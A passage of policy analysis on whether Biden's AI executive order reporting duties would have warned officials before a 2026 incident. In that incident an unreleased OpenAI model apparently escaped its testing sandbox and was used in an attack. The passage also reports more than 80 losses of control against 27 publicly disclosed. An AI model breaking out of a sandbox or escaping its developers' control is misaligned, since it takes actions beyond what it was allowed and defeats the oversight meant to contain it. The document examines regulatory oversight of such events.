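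For safety, the court order he wants may matter more than the money. A judge who found a public nuisance could require OpenAI to fix its testing environment and punish it for contempt if it did not. That is much closer to the power critics wanted in 2023 than anything in section 4.2(a), although a court could use it only after the harm had occurred and the state had won its case. Both claims rest on statutes that California already had while Biden's order was in force, rather than on a new AI law, so developers in 2023 were less free from consequences than one would conclude from the text of Biden's order alone.

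### What Biden's reporting duty would have added

Suppose Trump had kept Biden's order and BIS's quarterly reporting rule had been in force in 2026. If the unreleased model in the attack was above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to report its plans to train it and the results of its hacking tests. These reports would have shown that the models could break into computer systems, but officials already knew that after Mythos, and Commerce Department staff had tested GPT-5.6 themselves.

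Officials needed to know that OpenAI's sandbox was not secure. Section 4.2(a) of the order required developers to report how they protected the training process and the model weights, but OpenAI could have done so without describing where it ran its tests. The order did not require incident reports. BIS's proposal would have let officials request other information about a model's "safety and reliability", which could have included escapes from a sandbox, but officials would have had to think to ask about them.

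The timing would also have been tight. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If BIS had taken two weeks to send its questions, OpenAI's spring answers would have been due on 29 May under the rule. Officials could have been warned before the July attack if OpenAI had recognized the problem by then and BIS had asked about it. Otherwise, the next answers would have been due on 28 August, two days after OpenAI published its report on the incident.

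Even with a warning in May, officials could not have stopped the tests. They could only have asked OpenAI to fix the sandbox first, and it might have agreed. Its engineers might also have examined the sandbox more carefully if the company had been required to describe it to the government, but that is a guess.

The power to demand records would have been more useful after the attack. METR and Redwood Research had agreed to study only 18 days of activity and not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. Members of Congress asked for records with little success. Bonta had a subpoena, announced in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He complains that OpenAI withheld most of what he wanted, but his office learned of more than 80 losses of control, whereas the company had publicly disclosed 27. Federal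 officials could have used section 705 of the DPA to question OpenAI's engineers under oath. They did not need Biden's order for that, since section 705 was still in force in July 2026.
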